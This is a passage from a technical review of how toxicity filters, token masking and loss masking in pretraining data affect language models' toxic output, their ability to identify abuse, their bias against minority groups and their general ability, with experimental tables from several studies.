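Fixed lists of identity terms are also much too short. In *NLPGuard*, Greco, Zhou and colleagues (2024) measured how much each word contributed to a trained classifier's toxic predictions. They then asked GPT-3.5 which of the 400 most influential words referred to characteristics protected by British equality law, such as race, religion and disability. It chose 93, whereas a dictionary of 51 identity terms from earlier research contained only 9 of the 400. GPT-3.5 included somewhat too many, since two human experts chose 72 and 66, but even 66 is more than seven times the number in the dictionary.

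They then changed the training comments in five ways and retrained the classifier each time.

| Change to the training data | Identity words among the top 400 | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 0.815 |
| Delete comments containing the words | 37 | 0.816 |
| Delete only the words | 40 | 0.828 |
| Replace each word with a similar one | 56 | 0.812 |
| Replace each word with a broader term | 51 | 0.812 |
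| Add copies that use similar words | 80 | 0.783 |

Deleting single words worked about as well as deleting whole comments, and it kept about 6,000 more comments. Replacing words worked less well, probably because many of the substitutes were themselves identity terms.

Deleting the words did not solve the problem. Of the 40 identity words that remained influential, 21 were among the original 93. These had been deleted from the training comments, so their influence presumably came from BERT's pretraining. The other 19 were new, showing that the classifier had begun to rely on different identity words. A developer would have to repeat the process, and some bias would remain as long as the underlying model had learned it from unmasked text.

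### Identity terms in recent classifiers

Hartmann and colleagues concluded in 2025 that commercial moderation services still rely too heavily on identity terms. The services often flagged harmless text that contained a familiar term. They also missed hate that referred to a group by a new or indirect name, which masking the familiar terms would not fix.

*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) measures how much hate-speech detectors depend on words such as "Muslim" and "female". It excludes examples with slurs because a slur can be reasonable evidence of toxicity. That is sensible for most slurs, but not for reclaimed ones.

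The more serious bias in the newest classifiers may be in the hateful text they miss. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four language models from Chinese companies in September 2026, using 421 sentence templates from *HateCheck*, each filled in with seven groups in turn. All four models classified more than 95% of the test suite correctly, averaged over hateful and harmless sentences. But Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often.

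Hy4 classified "I really can't stand trans people like you" as hate speech, but classified the same sentence about women as personal dislike of an individual. Adding a definition of hate speech that explicitly covers sex reduced its gap only to 6.7 points, a change that could be due to chance.

False alarms showed much less bias when the sentences were identical except for the group named. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Most of these errors were on reclaimed slurs, which the test includes for only some groups. On the matched sentences, the gap shrank to 3.6 points. Replacing group names with a placeholder might work better for misses than for false alarms, because the model would have to give the same verdict on women as on everyone else. Wang and Song did not try this.

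### Starring out offensive words

Developers could also replace the offensive words in a corpus with asterisks or a placeholder. No published experiment seems to compare a language model trained on such text with one trained on the original, so the effects mostly have to be inferred.

The effect of masking would depend largely on how much of each word remains. *The State of Profanity Obfuscation in Natural Language Processing* (2022) surveys how researchers print swear words in their papers and finds that they most often replace the vowels, as in "f\*cking". People can still read this, and a language model would probably learn it as another spelling of the same word. If a placeholder replaces the entire word, the model cannot learn the spelling, but the rest of the sentence may still reveal a lot about the word.

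In *Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace*, Wang, Sudhakar and Ji (2021) used a toxicity classifier to mask words automatically. They hid the word that contributed most to a comment's toxicity score, then the next, until the score fell below 0.25. One insult became "you're a complete ___ if that's what you think", which is still plainly hostile despite its low score. They used the masked sentences to find the part of BERT's internal representation that corresponds to toxicity, and did not train a language model on them. A model trained on many such sentences could learn that an insult belongs in the gap and supply one it had learned elsewhere.

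Using the same placeholder for every word would also erase the distinction between reclaimed and hostile slurs, and between slurs against different groups. But starring out words would preserve the surrounding text, which can be a lot of text. *Raply* (2024) describes a program that writes rap lyrics. Its developers removed entire songs that contained slurs, because deleting single words could have broken the structure of the lyrics. This reduced their corpus by 30%, from 15,282 songs to 10,748.

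### Filtering single tokens in pretraining

The closest thing to a test of placeholders in pretraining is Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). They tried to keep language models from learning medicine without damaging their knowledge of biology. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects, which their models were too small to master. They compared deleting whole documents, replacing medical tokens with a placeholder, and loss masking.

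Loss masking omits the term −log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁) from the training loss whenever wₜ is a marked token. In the sentence about the parking rules, the model isn't trained to predict "crap", but the word remains in the context used to predict "and moved out".

To decide which tokens to mark, Rathi and Radford went through four steps:

1. They ran text through Google's Gemma 2 and a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into thousands of features. Many features respond to a recognisable subject.
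2. They had Claude describe the features and pick out the medical ones, which left about 600 after a quality check.
3. They marked a token as medical if at least two of these features responded strongly. They then added neighbouring tokens that activated any of the features, so that the whole phrase "insert the catheter" counted and not just "catheter".
4. They trained a small classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens and used it to mark the full corpus, since running Gemma 2 on everything would have cost too much.

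The small classifier uses the text on both sides of each token, because a word like "virus" can refer to medicine or to computers. Its F1 was 0.894 on a test set whose labels came from the first three steps.

Filtering tokens was more precise than filtering documents. When both methods made models equally bad at predicting medical text, token filtering harmed their predictions of biology text less. This advantage grew with size across models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. An unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as the largest model trained with placeholders using only about 1/7,000 of the computing power. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models did little better than guessing.

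Placeholders were also harder to undo than loss masking. When Rathi and Radford trained the largest models further on medical text, the placeholder model needed about four times as much text as the loss-masking model to catch up with an unfiltered model. A likely reason is that loss masking still lets a model see medical words and learn something about them from the text that follows them.

### What carries over to offensive language

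The gain in precision probably carries over. C4's rule deletes a whole school board report because it contains the word "sex", whereas a token filter would remove only one word or phrase. Developers could get some of this benefit with an ordinary term list by masking each match instead of deleting the page. A classifier that considers context could also flag hateful phrases that contain no rude words.

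The figure of 7,000 is much less likely to apply. A model has to read widely to learn the many facts that make up medical knowledge, but it may need only a few unmasked examples to learn a common insult, because the insult is a single word used in predictable places.

Labels would also be a bigger problem for offensive text than for medical text, because people disagree far more about whether a phrase is offensive than about whether it is medical. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of their labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. They found that a poor classifier can still work if it marks tokens very aggressively and the model is large enough, but marking so aggressively also makes the model somewhat worse at everything else.

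After training to refuse medical questions, the placeholder model refused them about twice as often as an unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. Rathi and Radford argue that toxicity is different, so hiding abuse from a model may not make it easier to teach the model to reject abuse. A model can learn to refuse medical questions by noticing unfamiliar words, but a toxic sentence is made up largely of words that the model has seen in other contexts.

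Another of their tests supports this explanation. The filtered models could separate medical text from other text almost as well as an unfiltered model, but they struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease. The difference between a quoted slur and a hostile one is similarly fine, and a model that had seen only placeholders would probably be bad at recognizing it.

### Reading toxic text without learning to write it

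Anything a model learns from masked medical words is a leak, but a developer may want it to learn from masked offensive words, since removing toxic text tends to make models worse at recognising abuse. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) uses loss masking for this purpose, in a method called SLUNG ("Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate"). If someone posts an insult and another user replies "Please don't call me that", the model is not trained to write the insult, but it has to make some sense of it to predict the reply.

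They also tested a harsher version called unlikelihood training, which penalizes marked tokens rather than ignoring them. For each marked token, it adds −log(1 − p) to the total loss, where p is the probability the model gave the token. This penalty is about 0.01 when p is 1% and 2.3 when p is 90%, so training makes the model less likely to predict the token.

The researchers took OLMo 1B, whose corpus had already gone through a toxicity filter, and repeated the last 4 billion tokens of its training. They replaced about 5% of this text with Reddit posts that had failed the filter. They compared models trained with the two versions of SLUNG to the original OLMo, a model trained in the ordinary way on the same posts, and a model whose Reddit text included only the harmless sentences.

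To measure recognition, they trained a simple classifier to detect toxic comments using OLMo's internal activity. To measure toxic generation, they gave OLMo 2,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and scored its output with Perspective. Ordinary training on the toxic posts made OLMo write much more toxic text. Both versions of SLUNG largely avoided this and improved recognition more than ordinary training did. Training on the harmless Reddit sentences did not improve recognition, so the gain came from the toxic text and not from greater familiarity with Reddit.

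Unlikelihood training made the model slightly worse at predicting harmless Reddit posts, probably because it discouraged the site's general style along with the abuse. Plain loss masking did not have this effect, and it also worked better with larger amounts of toxic text, though toxic generation still rose a little as the amount increased. Both versions kept their advantage after the researchers trained the models to follow instructions.

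The researchers scored whole sentences and marked every token in those that exceeded the threshold, so this was not really word-level masking. For plain loss masking, they set the threshold extremely low, at a toxicity score of 0.0001 out of 1, and so masked 115 million of the 212 million tokens they had added, presumably including many harmless ones. The recognition test also shows only that information about toxicity is present inside the model, not that the model would use it when someone asks whether a comment is abusive.

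In a second experiment, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues trained OLMo on facts about invented authors, with and without loss masking of the authors' names. After ordinary training, 34% of the model's answers used a name and 28% were fully right. After loss masking, only 4% used a name and 21% were fully right; the model often wrote "he" or "she" instead. That would be useful for names a model should not repeat. But if a developer masked "gay" or "Muslim" along with the slurs, the model might learn what the words mean and still avoid writing them, even when someone asks about the history of gay rights.

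## Training experiments: what models gain and lose

Researchers can measure a filter's effect on a model by training two models that differ only in whether their training text was filtered. This requires paying for at least two pretraining runs, so few have done it. They have mostly used models with one or two billion parameters, trained each version once, and tested toxicity classifiers more often than term lists.

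### Filtering C4 at five thresholds

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) made the fullest set of comparisons in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, training 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. They used some of the models to test the effects of the text's age or sources, and the rest to test filters. They started from two corpora: a copy of C4 made without the term list, and the Pile, a public collection from 22 sources such as books, computer code and medical papers. They scored every document with Perspective and removed those above a threshold, testing five thresholds from 0.95 down to 0.3. They also tested C4's original term-list rule and an inverse filter that removes the lowest-scoring documents.

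The researchers measured toxic generation by having each model continue prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and prompts that mention a gender, race or religion. They measured toxicity identification by training each model further on labelled examples and calculating its AUC on four tests, one from ToxiGen and three from two other collections. They tested general ability with more than two dozen sets of questions.

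| Perspective filter on C4 | Text kept | Chance of a toxic continuation after a harmless prompt | Toxic generation | Toxicity identification | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse (drops scores below 0.06) | 92% | 49.6% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7 |
| None | 100% | 41.8% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drops scores above 0.95 | 98% | 41.9% | 0 | −0.7% | +0.2 |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | 40.3% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7 |
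| Above 0.7 | 86% | 34.8% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2 |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | 30.0% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0 |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | 19.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7 |

The third column gives the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic. The last three columns give the change from the unfiltered model, averaged over all tests of each kind.

Filtering therefore reduces toxic generation but also makes models worse at identifying toxicity. The strictest filter halved toxic generation, but it also lowered the average AUC from 88.9 to 84.3, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The model lost about 12% of its advantage over guessing, even after further training on labelled examples of abuse. This suggests that such training does not fully make up for what the filter removed.

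Moderate thresholds give a much better trade-off between reducing toxic generation and preserving identification. On C4, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 accounts for about two thirds of the total loss in identification but only a third of the fall in toxic generation. On the Pile, a threshold of 0.3 had a smaller effect on both, cutting toxic generation by 31.1% and identification by 2.7%, so the steep loss at 0.3 may be specific to C4 or to that one training run.

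Longpre and colleagues recommend the inverse filter to developers who mainly want a model to identify abuse, because it beat the other toxicity filters on all four tests. But its lead over the unfiltered model was at most 2 points on any test. The paper gives two sets of scores for a model trained on all of C4, and they differ by about as much. One set is 1.9 points higher on one test and 1.6 points lower on another, although the averages are almost equal. The general pattern across thresholds is therefore more reliable than any single figure in the table.

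### The term list in the same experiments

Longpre and colleagues report the most direct evidence on how C4's term list affects a model, though only in an appendix. The list removed 21% of the text in C4, the same share that Dodge and colleagues found in their audit. The table below pairs the list with the Perspective threshold that had the most similar effect on each corpus.

| Corpus | Filter | Text removed | Toxic generation | Toxicity identification |
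|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | Term list | 21% | −25.6% | −1.8% |
| C4 | Perspective, above 0.7 | 14% | −23.8% | −1.6% |
| The Pile | Term list | 29% | −28.0% | −1.6% |
| The Pile | Perspective, above 0.5 | 19% | −26.7% | −1.6% |

Filtering with the term list reduced toxic generation by about a quarter, but on both corpora it removed roughly 50% more text than filtering with Perspective did for a similar result. This is expected, since the list deletes a whole page because of one word. The comparison somewhat favours Perspective, because Perspective also scored the models' output.

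Using a list instead of a classifier doesn't avoid the trade-off, because the list lowered identification about as much as the matching classifier did. The AUC barely changed on ToxiGen, from 91.1 to 90.7, probably because hateful statements without rude words stay in the corpus. It fell more, from 84.2 to 81.8, on a collection of posts meant to mislead detectors, which was the test with the lowest scores.

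### What a term list costs in general ability

Longpre and colleagues reported question-answering scores only for the Perspective filters. The evidence on how much filtering with a term list reduces general ability comes from a much smaller experiment in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*. Researchers at Cohere, an AI company in Toronto, trained two models with 128 million parameters, one on unfiltered text and one on text without the documents that contained a listed word. They used a different list from Shutterstock's and removed identity terms such as "asian" from it. The filtered model correctly predicted the last word of a passage 46.2% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the unfiltered model.

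They also measured perplexity, which indicates how badly a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average loss that training tries to lower:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁) )

N is the number of words or tokens in the text. A model with a perplexity of 80 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing each word from 80 equally likely options, so a lower figure is better. On a collection of news sentences, the filtered model had a perplexity of 80.4 and the unfiltered model 73.1.

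The filtered model was also worse at predicting text without any listed words. When the researchers removed the test sentences that contained listed words, about 2.3% of the total, its perplexity was still 10% higher than the unfiltered model's. Its worse performance was therefore not due only to words missing from its training data. This fits the idea that a list discards a lot of ordinary writing, but the result comes from one pair of tiny models.

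The same researchers also proposed conditional-likelihood filtration. They wrote a few trigger phrases, short statements of views they wanted to exclude, such as white supremacist slogans. A language model trained on unfiltered text then calculates log p(t | d), where t is a trigger phrase and d is the opening of a document. If the phrase is a likely continuation, the document probably expresses similar views. The filter removes any document that scores above −4.0 for at least one phrase. This can catch a hateful page that contains no rude words, but human readers judged only 9.4% of the documents proposed for removal to be harmful and 83.2% to be harmless.

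The researchers applied this filter after the term list and trained models with 355 million parameters on the remaining text. These models' output was less toxic than that of models trained on text filtered with the list alone. They also did better on the two prediction tests, even though they trained on only a subset of the same documents. The researchers conclude that the remaining text was higher quality. Chance differences between training runs could also explain the improvement, and if so, they could explain part of the term list's apparent harm to performance.

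### Less abuse or less text

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that question answering may have got worse because the filtered models had less text, rather than because the removed text was toxic. Every model trained for the same number of steps, covering about 185 billion tokens. A model with 61% of C4 therefore trained on each page about 1.6 times as often as the unfiltered model, and its text contained fewer facts. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed to train another model on C4 with 39% of the text removed at random.

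Some of their other results suggest that the choice of text matters more than the amount. A quality filter that removed 54% of C4 raised question answering by 0.7 points. Leaving code and mathematics out of the Pile removed 19% of the text and lowered scores by only 0.1 points, whereas leaving out books removed 7% and lowered them by 2.7. Books were also the most profane and sexual part of the Pile, and a quality classifier rated them highly. In C4, documents with high toxicity scores were about 2.5 times as long as the average. A toxicity filter probably discards many long, informative documents along with the abuse, so the model doesn't learn what they contain.

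Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), in *Dolma*, found that filtering improved models' general ability. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on up to 150 billion tokens of web text and gave them eight standard tests. Their classifiers removed individual sentences rather than whole documents. A loose threshold of 0.4 removed 5.5–7.3% of the text, and a strict one of 0.0004 removed 29.1–34.9%. Models trained with either threshold did better than models trained on unfiltered text, and the strict threshold generally gave the best results.

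The amount of text available could explain much of the disagreement with Longpre and colleagues. Soldaini and colleagues drew on trillions of tokens, so a model could train on 150 billion without repeating text, even after strict filtering. A threshold as low as 0.0004 may also have worked partly as a quality filter, since it removes sentences that almost nobody would call toxic. Soldaini and colleagues still chose the loose threshold for the finished corpus, because their other filters removed mostly different text and the losses added up. They compared thresholds by their effect on general ability, so the experiment provides little evidence about how filtering affects a model's tendency to generate toxic text or its ability to identify it.

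Wang and colleagues avoided the problem in their SLUNG experiments by training every version on the same number of tokens. They also trained each version three times. The trade-off still appeared when they trained the model on toxic posts in the usual way. Perplexity on ordinary text was between 10.82 and 10.83 for every version they retrained, so the toxic posts did not visibly harm general prediction.

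The researchers also varied the amount of toxic text from 20 million to 320 million tokens, and recognition kept improving as the amount grew. The trade-off in the older experiments therefore probably did not come only from a shortage of text. But the model was trained on the toxic posts only at the end of pretraining, and a model trained on abusive text throughout might behave differently.

### Human ratings after strict filtering

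All these measurements of toxic generation depend on Perspective. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) checked its scores against human judgments. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 after removing documents that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents respectively.

These thresholds are extremely strict. Perspective's documentation recommends a threshold between 0.3 and 0.9, according to Longpre and colleagues. Google had already applied the term list to this version of C4, and only 0.6% of the remaining documents scored 0.5 or higher, so nearly everything Welbl and colleagues removed was harmless by the usual standard. Their results show the effect of adding a strict classifier to a term list and can't be used to determine the effect of the list itself.

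Without the extra filter, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a harmless prompt was toxic was 0.44. It fell to 0.28, 0.20 and 0.17 as the threshold dropped. For toxic prompts, the chance fell from 0.87 without the filter to 0.41 at the strictest threshold. The benefit per document removed shrinks quickly. Lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.05 discarded another 35% of the original corpus but reduced the chance for harmless prompts by only 0.03.

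In the human test, at least three annotators read each of 300 continuations per model and judged whether it added to the toxicity of the prompt. The average human rating fell roughly in line with the average Perspective score, so the models had in fact become less toxic. The annotators also found the filtered models' writing about as comprehensible, grammatical and consistent with the prompt as before.

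Perspective's individual scores became much less reliable, however. Among continuations that it scored above 0.75, annotators judged a much smaller share to be toxic when the model had gone through strong filtering. In the most heavily treated models, some of which also filtered their output, most of these high scores were false alarms. Of the strictest model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Once a filter has removed most real abuse from a model's output, much of what Perspective still flags only mentions a group. Further filtering to lower the score may simply teach the model to avoid mentioning those groups.

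The same problem affected a comparison of dialects. After strict filtering, the chance of a toxic continuation, as measured by Perspective, was 0.22 for tweets in African American English and 0.14 for tweets in White-aligned English. Human annotators read 100 continuations for each dialect and gave average ratings of 0.02 and 0.04 respectively, a difference well within the margin of error.

### Predicting text by and about minorities

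Strict filtering also made the models worse at predicting text, especially toxic text. Welbl and colleagues report losses, which can be exponentiated to give perplexities. At the strictest threshold, perplexity rose from about 10 to 12 on the least toxic documents in C4, and from about 14 to 34 on documents with a toxicity score of at least 0.5. The rise on toxic documents is partly intended, since a model that assigns abuse a low probability is less likely to write it, but the rise on harmless documents is only a drawback.

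The model trained with the strictest filter predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. Its accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage dropped from 50.1% to 34.9%. Part of this drop must come from training on only 22% of the documents. A simple toxicity detector built on the model's internal activity also became less accurate, with F1 falling from 0.78 to 0.73. This agrees with the trade-off that Longpre and colleagues found later.

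To test the effect on minorities, Welbl and colleagues compared losses on Wikipedia sentences about different groups and on tweets in different dialects. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about actresses and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. After filtering, the loss rose more for actresses. Among ethnic groups, it rose most on sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. Filtering therefore created new differences between groups and did not only enlarge existing ones.

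The unfiltered model already had a much higher loss on tweets in African American English (5.53, a perplexity of about 252) than on tweets in White-aligned English (4.77, a perplexity of about 118). C4's term list may have contributed to this gap. Filtering widened it.

A small change in loss does not prove that a model treats groups equally. Welbl and colleagues demonstrate this for systems that discard some of their own outputs. If a text of n tokens has at least probability ε of being kept, its loss can rise by at most −(ln ε)/n per token. With ε at 1% and a text of 100 tokens, the rise is at most 0.046, which is easy to overlook, yet the system could have become up to 100 times less likely to produce that text. Welbl and colleagues expect similar problems with filtered training data, so they recommend treating large gaps in loss as evidence of bias, but not small gaps as evidence of fairness.

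### Filtered data and steered output in the GPT-2 study

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found larger gaps, and other researchers often cite the paper as a warning against filtering data. (They are not the Xu and colleagues who worked on Facebook's chatbots.) Most of their evidence concerns something else, though. They took a medium-sized version of GPT-2, which had already gone through pretraining, and tried four ways of making it less toxic:

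- They trained it further on online comments that people had labelled non-toxic.
- PPLM uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal activity as it writes.
- GeDi combines the model's word probabilities with those of a smaller model trained on non-toxic text.
- Output filtering has the model write ten continuations and keeps the least toxic.

Of the four methods, only further training changes the text the model learns from, and it leaves the original pretraining corpus unchanged. The other three only steer or select the output. None of the four uses a term list.

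Xu and colleagues compared non-toxic tweets in African American English with versions of the same tweets in White-aligned English, so a difference in subject could not explain the results. Before any treatment, the model's perplexity was about three times as high on the African American English versions. As GeDi's strength increased, this ratio rose to almost 400. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mention a minority.

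The figure of 400 comes from an extreme setting of a steering method, so it does not measure the effect of filtering a corpus. The researchers also found that further training on non-toxic comments raised perplexity more on African American English and on mentions of minorities, but they show the size only in a chart. Crowd workers compared each method's continuations with the original model's and rated them less fluent for every method except further training. Continuations from all the methods tended to go off topic when the prompt was in African American English.

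Xu and colleagues blame known biases in labelled comments, which leave a "non-toxic" collection with too little harmless text that is in the dialect or mentions minorities. A model trained on that collection becomes worse at predicting both kinds of text. This explanation should apply to any corpus filtered by a biased classifier. It applies less well to a term list, which removes text in the dialect only when it contains a listed word. The researchers also trained on comments but tested on tweets, which accounts for some of the general rise in perplexity.

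Both of these 2021 studies used models very small and old by current standards. They attributed the problem to bias in toxicity classifiers. Tests from 2024 and 2025 still found that bias, so the risk probably remains, though its size in a modern model is unknown.

### Do large models need filters at all?

More recently, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) questioned whether developers should filter web text at all. For *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, they took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions. One kept only pages in English, another only pages without much repetition, and a third only pages with enough common English words. The other two reproduced the filtering for RefinedWeb, the corpus by Penedo and colleagues, and DCLM-Baseline, a public corpus that also uses a quality classifier. The filters kept between 2% and 50% of the text.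 The researchers then trained models of several sizes on each version, repeating the text many times, to find the best result each version could give, however much compute it took.

The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, predicted text better after most kinds of filtering. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any of the five filtered versions. The researchers then added junk to the sample, either random strings of letters or extra web pages with their words in random order. The random strings did little harm to large models, and the scrambled pages improved them, apparently because words that belong together still appeared on the same page.

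They offer a simple mathematical model of why size helps. Suppose that a corpus mixes several tasks, and that a linear model of rank r can store only r independent patterns. If the inputs of different tasks never overlap, the smallest possible error is

σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + … + σ²ᵨ + noise

where the σ's measure the strength of the ρ patterns in the corpus, from strongest to weakest. If r is at least ρ, the sum is empty, so useless tasks do no harm. If r is smaller, the patterns compete for space and the model has to drop the weakest ones, which may include useful ones.

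Mohri and colleagues did not test toxic text in particular, as they used no toxicity classifier or term list and did not measure what the models wrote. The original recipe for RefinedWeb included a blocklist of adult websites, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of removing those sites from the effect of the filter's other removals. Their main measure was the loss on three collections of fairly clean text, and a model could predict such text extremely well and still write insults when prompted.

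The explanation also fits offensive text less well than it fits gibberish. A model can tell from the first few scrambled words that more will follow, so it can keep what it learns from such pages separate. But an insult can follow an ordinary opening, as the harmless prompts in RealToxicityPrompts show. Mohri and colleagues found a similar weakness in their own experiment, in which adding scrambled pages did not help a model predict the first token of a document, where no earlier text shows what kind of document it is.

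The result is relevant to the harmless text that filters remove by mistake. If large models can learn something even from scrambled pages, they can presumably learn much more from a school board report that a term list deleted. Models would then lose more from an imprecise filter as they grow and good text runs short. Mohri and colleagues did not test this for term lists, but it is a reasonable inference from their results.

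Unfiltered text may not be the better choice in practice for a long time. The researchers repeated the comparison with RefinedWeb on samples of up to 10 billion tokens and with models of up to 7 billion parameters. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass over the smallest sample, and about ten over the largest, before the unfiltered text gave better results. From this trend they project that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl archive would outperform training on RefinedWeb at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times the computation they estimate for the largest pretraining runs so far, about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

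The toxicity experiments used models much smaller than current ones. By the standard approximation of six operations per parameter per token, training each of Longpre and colleagues' models took about 1.7 × 10²¹ operations, roughly 300,000 times fewer than the largest runs. The trade-off could change in either direction at that scale. A larger model may need only a few surviving examples to learn to identify abuse, so filtering would weaken that ability less. But it may also learn to write abuse from only a few examples, in which case filtering would do less to prevent it.

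## Experiments that add later safety training

Most of the training experiments described above tested models straight from pretraining, but few people use a model in that state. Developers usually add post-training, often in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of good answers. In preference training, often done with direct preference optimization (DPO), it trains on pairs of answers to the same request and learns to make the better one more likely. If post-training removes most toxic output anyway, filtering the pretraining data has less benefit, and it may still make the model worse at identifying abuse.

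Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that toxic text in pretraining makes a model easier to detoxify afterwards, so that the finished model is less toxic than one trained on clean text.

### Adding 4chan to C4

Li and colleagues trained models with the OLMo 1B design on a fixed amount of C4 and varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for racist and sexist abuse. They raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, which increased the total from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens. Every model saw all the clean text, which avoided a problem in Longpre and colleagues' experiments, where filtering also reduced the amount of training data. They ran the training twice for each mixture.

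The "clean" text had already gone through the Shutterstock list. The experiment adds text far more hostile than most of the pages the list removed, rather than restoring those pages.

Before any post-training, the results matched the trade-off Longpre and colleagues had found. Models trained on more 4chan text were better at judging whether a ToxiGen statement was toxic, but up to a 4chan share of 20% they also wrote more toxic text. General ability hardly changed, with an average over eight standard tests of 51% or 52% for every mixture. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, accuracy rose from 31.2% without 4chan to 32.8% at a share of 20%, then fell to 31.4% at 25%. These scores are too close to the 25% expected from guessing for MMLU to be very informative about these models.

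### Why a rare concept might be hard to remove

Li and colleagues propose an explanation based on how a model stores concepts. At each point in a text, the model's internal activity is a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a position in a space with many dimensions. A concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in this space. Models seem to have more concepts than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap, which researchers call superposition. Li and colleagues suggest that a concept that is rare in the training data ends up sharing most of its direction with unrelated concepts. If toxicity is one of these rare concepts, pushing the model away from it would also damage the unrelated ones.

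They measure this overlap as entanglement. If vᵢ is the direction of concept i, with length 1, its entanglement is:

Eᵢ = the largest |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

The product vᵢ · vⱼ is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they coincide. The measure uses the absolute value because opposite directions, whose cosine is −1, interfere just as much as coinciding ones. If toxicity has an entanglement of 0.8, moving the model's activity 10 units away from toxicity also moves it 8 units along the direction of some other concept, compared with 2 units if the entanglement were 0.2.

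Some overlap is unavoidable. When N concepts share M dimensions and N is larger than M, the highest entanglement among them is at least:

√( (N − M) / ((N − 1)M) )

For three directions in a plane (N = 3, M = 2), the bound is 0.5, which three evenly spaced lines achieve. The bound applies to the concept that overlaps most with another. One concept can overlap very little with the rest if the others crowd together, which is what a developer would want for toxicity.

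Li and colleagues tested the idea on a tiny network whose internal space had four dimensions. Its training data came from three artificial processes, each producing four distinct sequences, so it had 12 features to store. With N = 12 and M = 4, the lower bound on entanglement is √(8/44), or 0.43. They made one process rare to varying degrees and trained the network ten times on each mixture. Features from the common processes had an entanglement of about 0.8, well above the bound. Features from the rare process started higher and fell towards the same level as their share of the data grew.

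This supports only part of the explanation. More data made a rare feature about as entangled as the others, but did not give it a direction of its own. The researchers did not measure entanglement in the OLMo models, where the number of concepts is unknown. Instead, they trained a simple classifier on the activity of each attention head (one of the 384 components that pass information between words) to separate toxic from harmless statements. The classifiers were slightly more accurate for the model with 25% 4chan text, by an average of 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points. But this model also had more heads whose classifiers were unusually accurate, and steering uses only the best heads.

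The researchers also listed the 50 word fragments closest to each model's toxicity direction. They counted about 11 toxic fragments for the 4chan model and 6 for the clean one. The 4chan model's list includes "Jew" and "Jews", and the clean model's includes "Gay". Both models seem to associate group names with toxicity, as Jigsaw's early classifier did. Steering along such a direction could discourage a model from mentioning these groups at all, but Li and colleagues did not check for this.

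### Steering and post-training

Activation steering changes a model's internal activity while it writes and leaves its weights alone. Li and colleagues used a version called inference-time intervention:

1. They trained a classifier on each attention head to find the direction that separates toxic from harmless text.
2. They selected the 30 heads that separated the two best.
3. As the model wrote, they shifted the activity of those heads away from toxicity by a set amount, which they called weak, medium or strong.

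Each model then continued 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, and Perspective scored the continuations from 0 to 100. The researchers also measured the models' loss on ordinary web text, because heavy steering may make a model's output harmless by turning it into nonsense. The table compares the clean model with the one that had 10% 4chan text.

| Treatment | ToxiGen: clean | ToxiGen: 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: clean | RealToxicityPrompts: 10% 4chan | Loss: clean | Loss: 10% 4chan |
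|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Written instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
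| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

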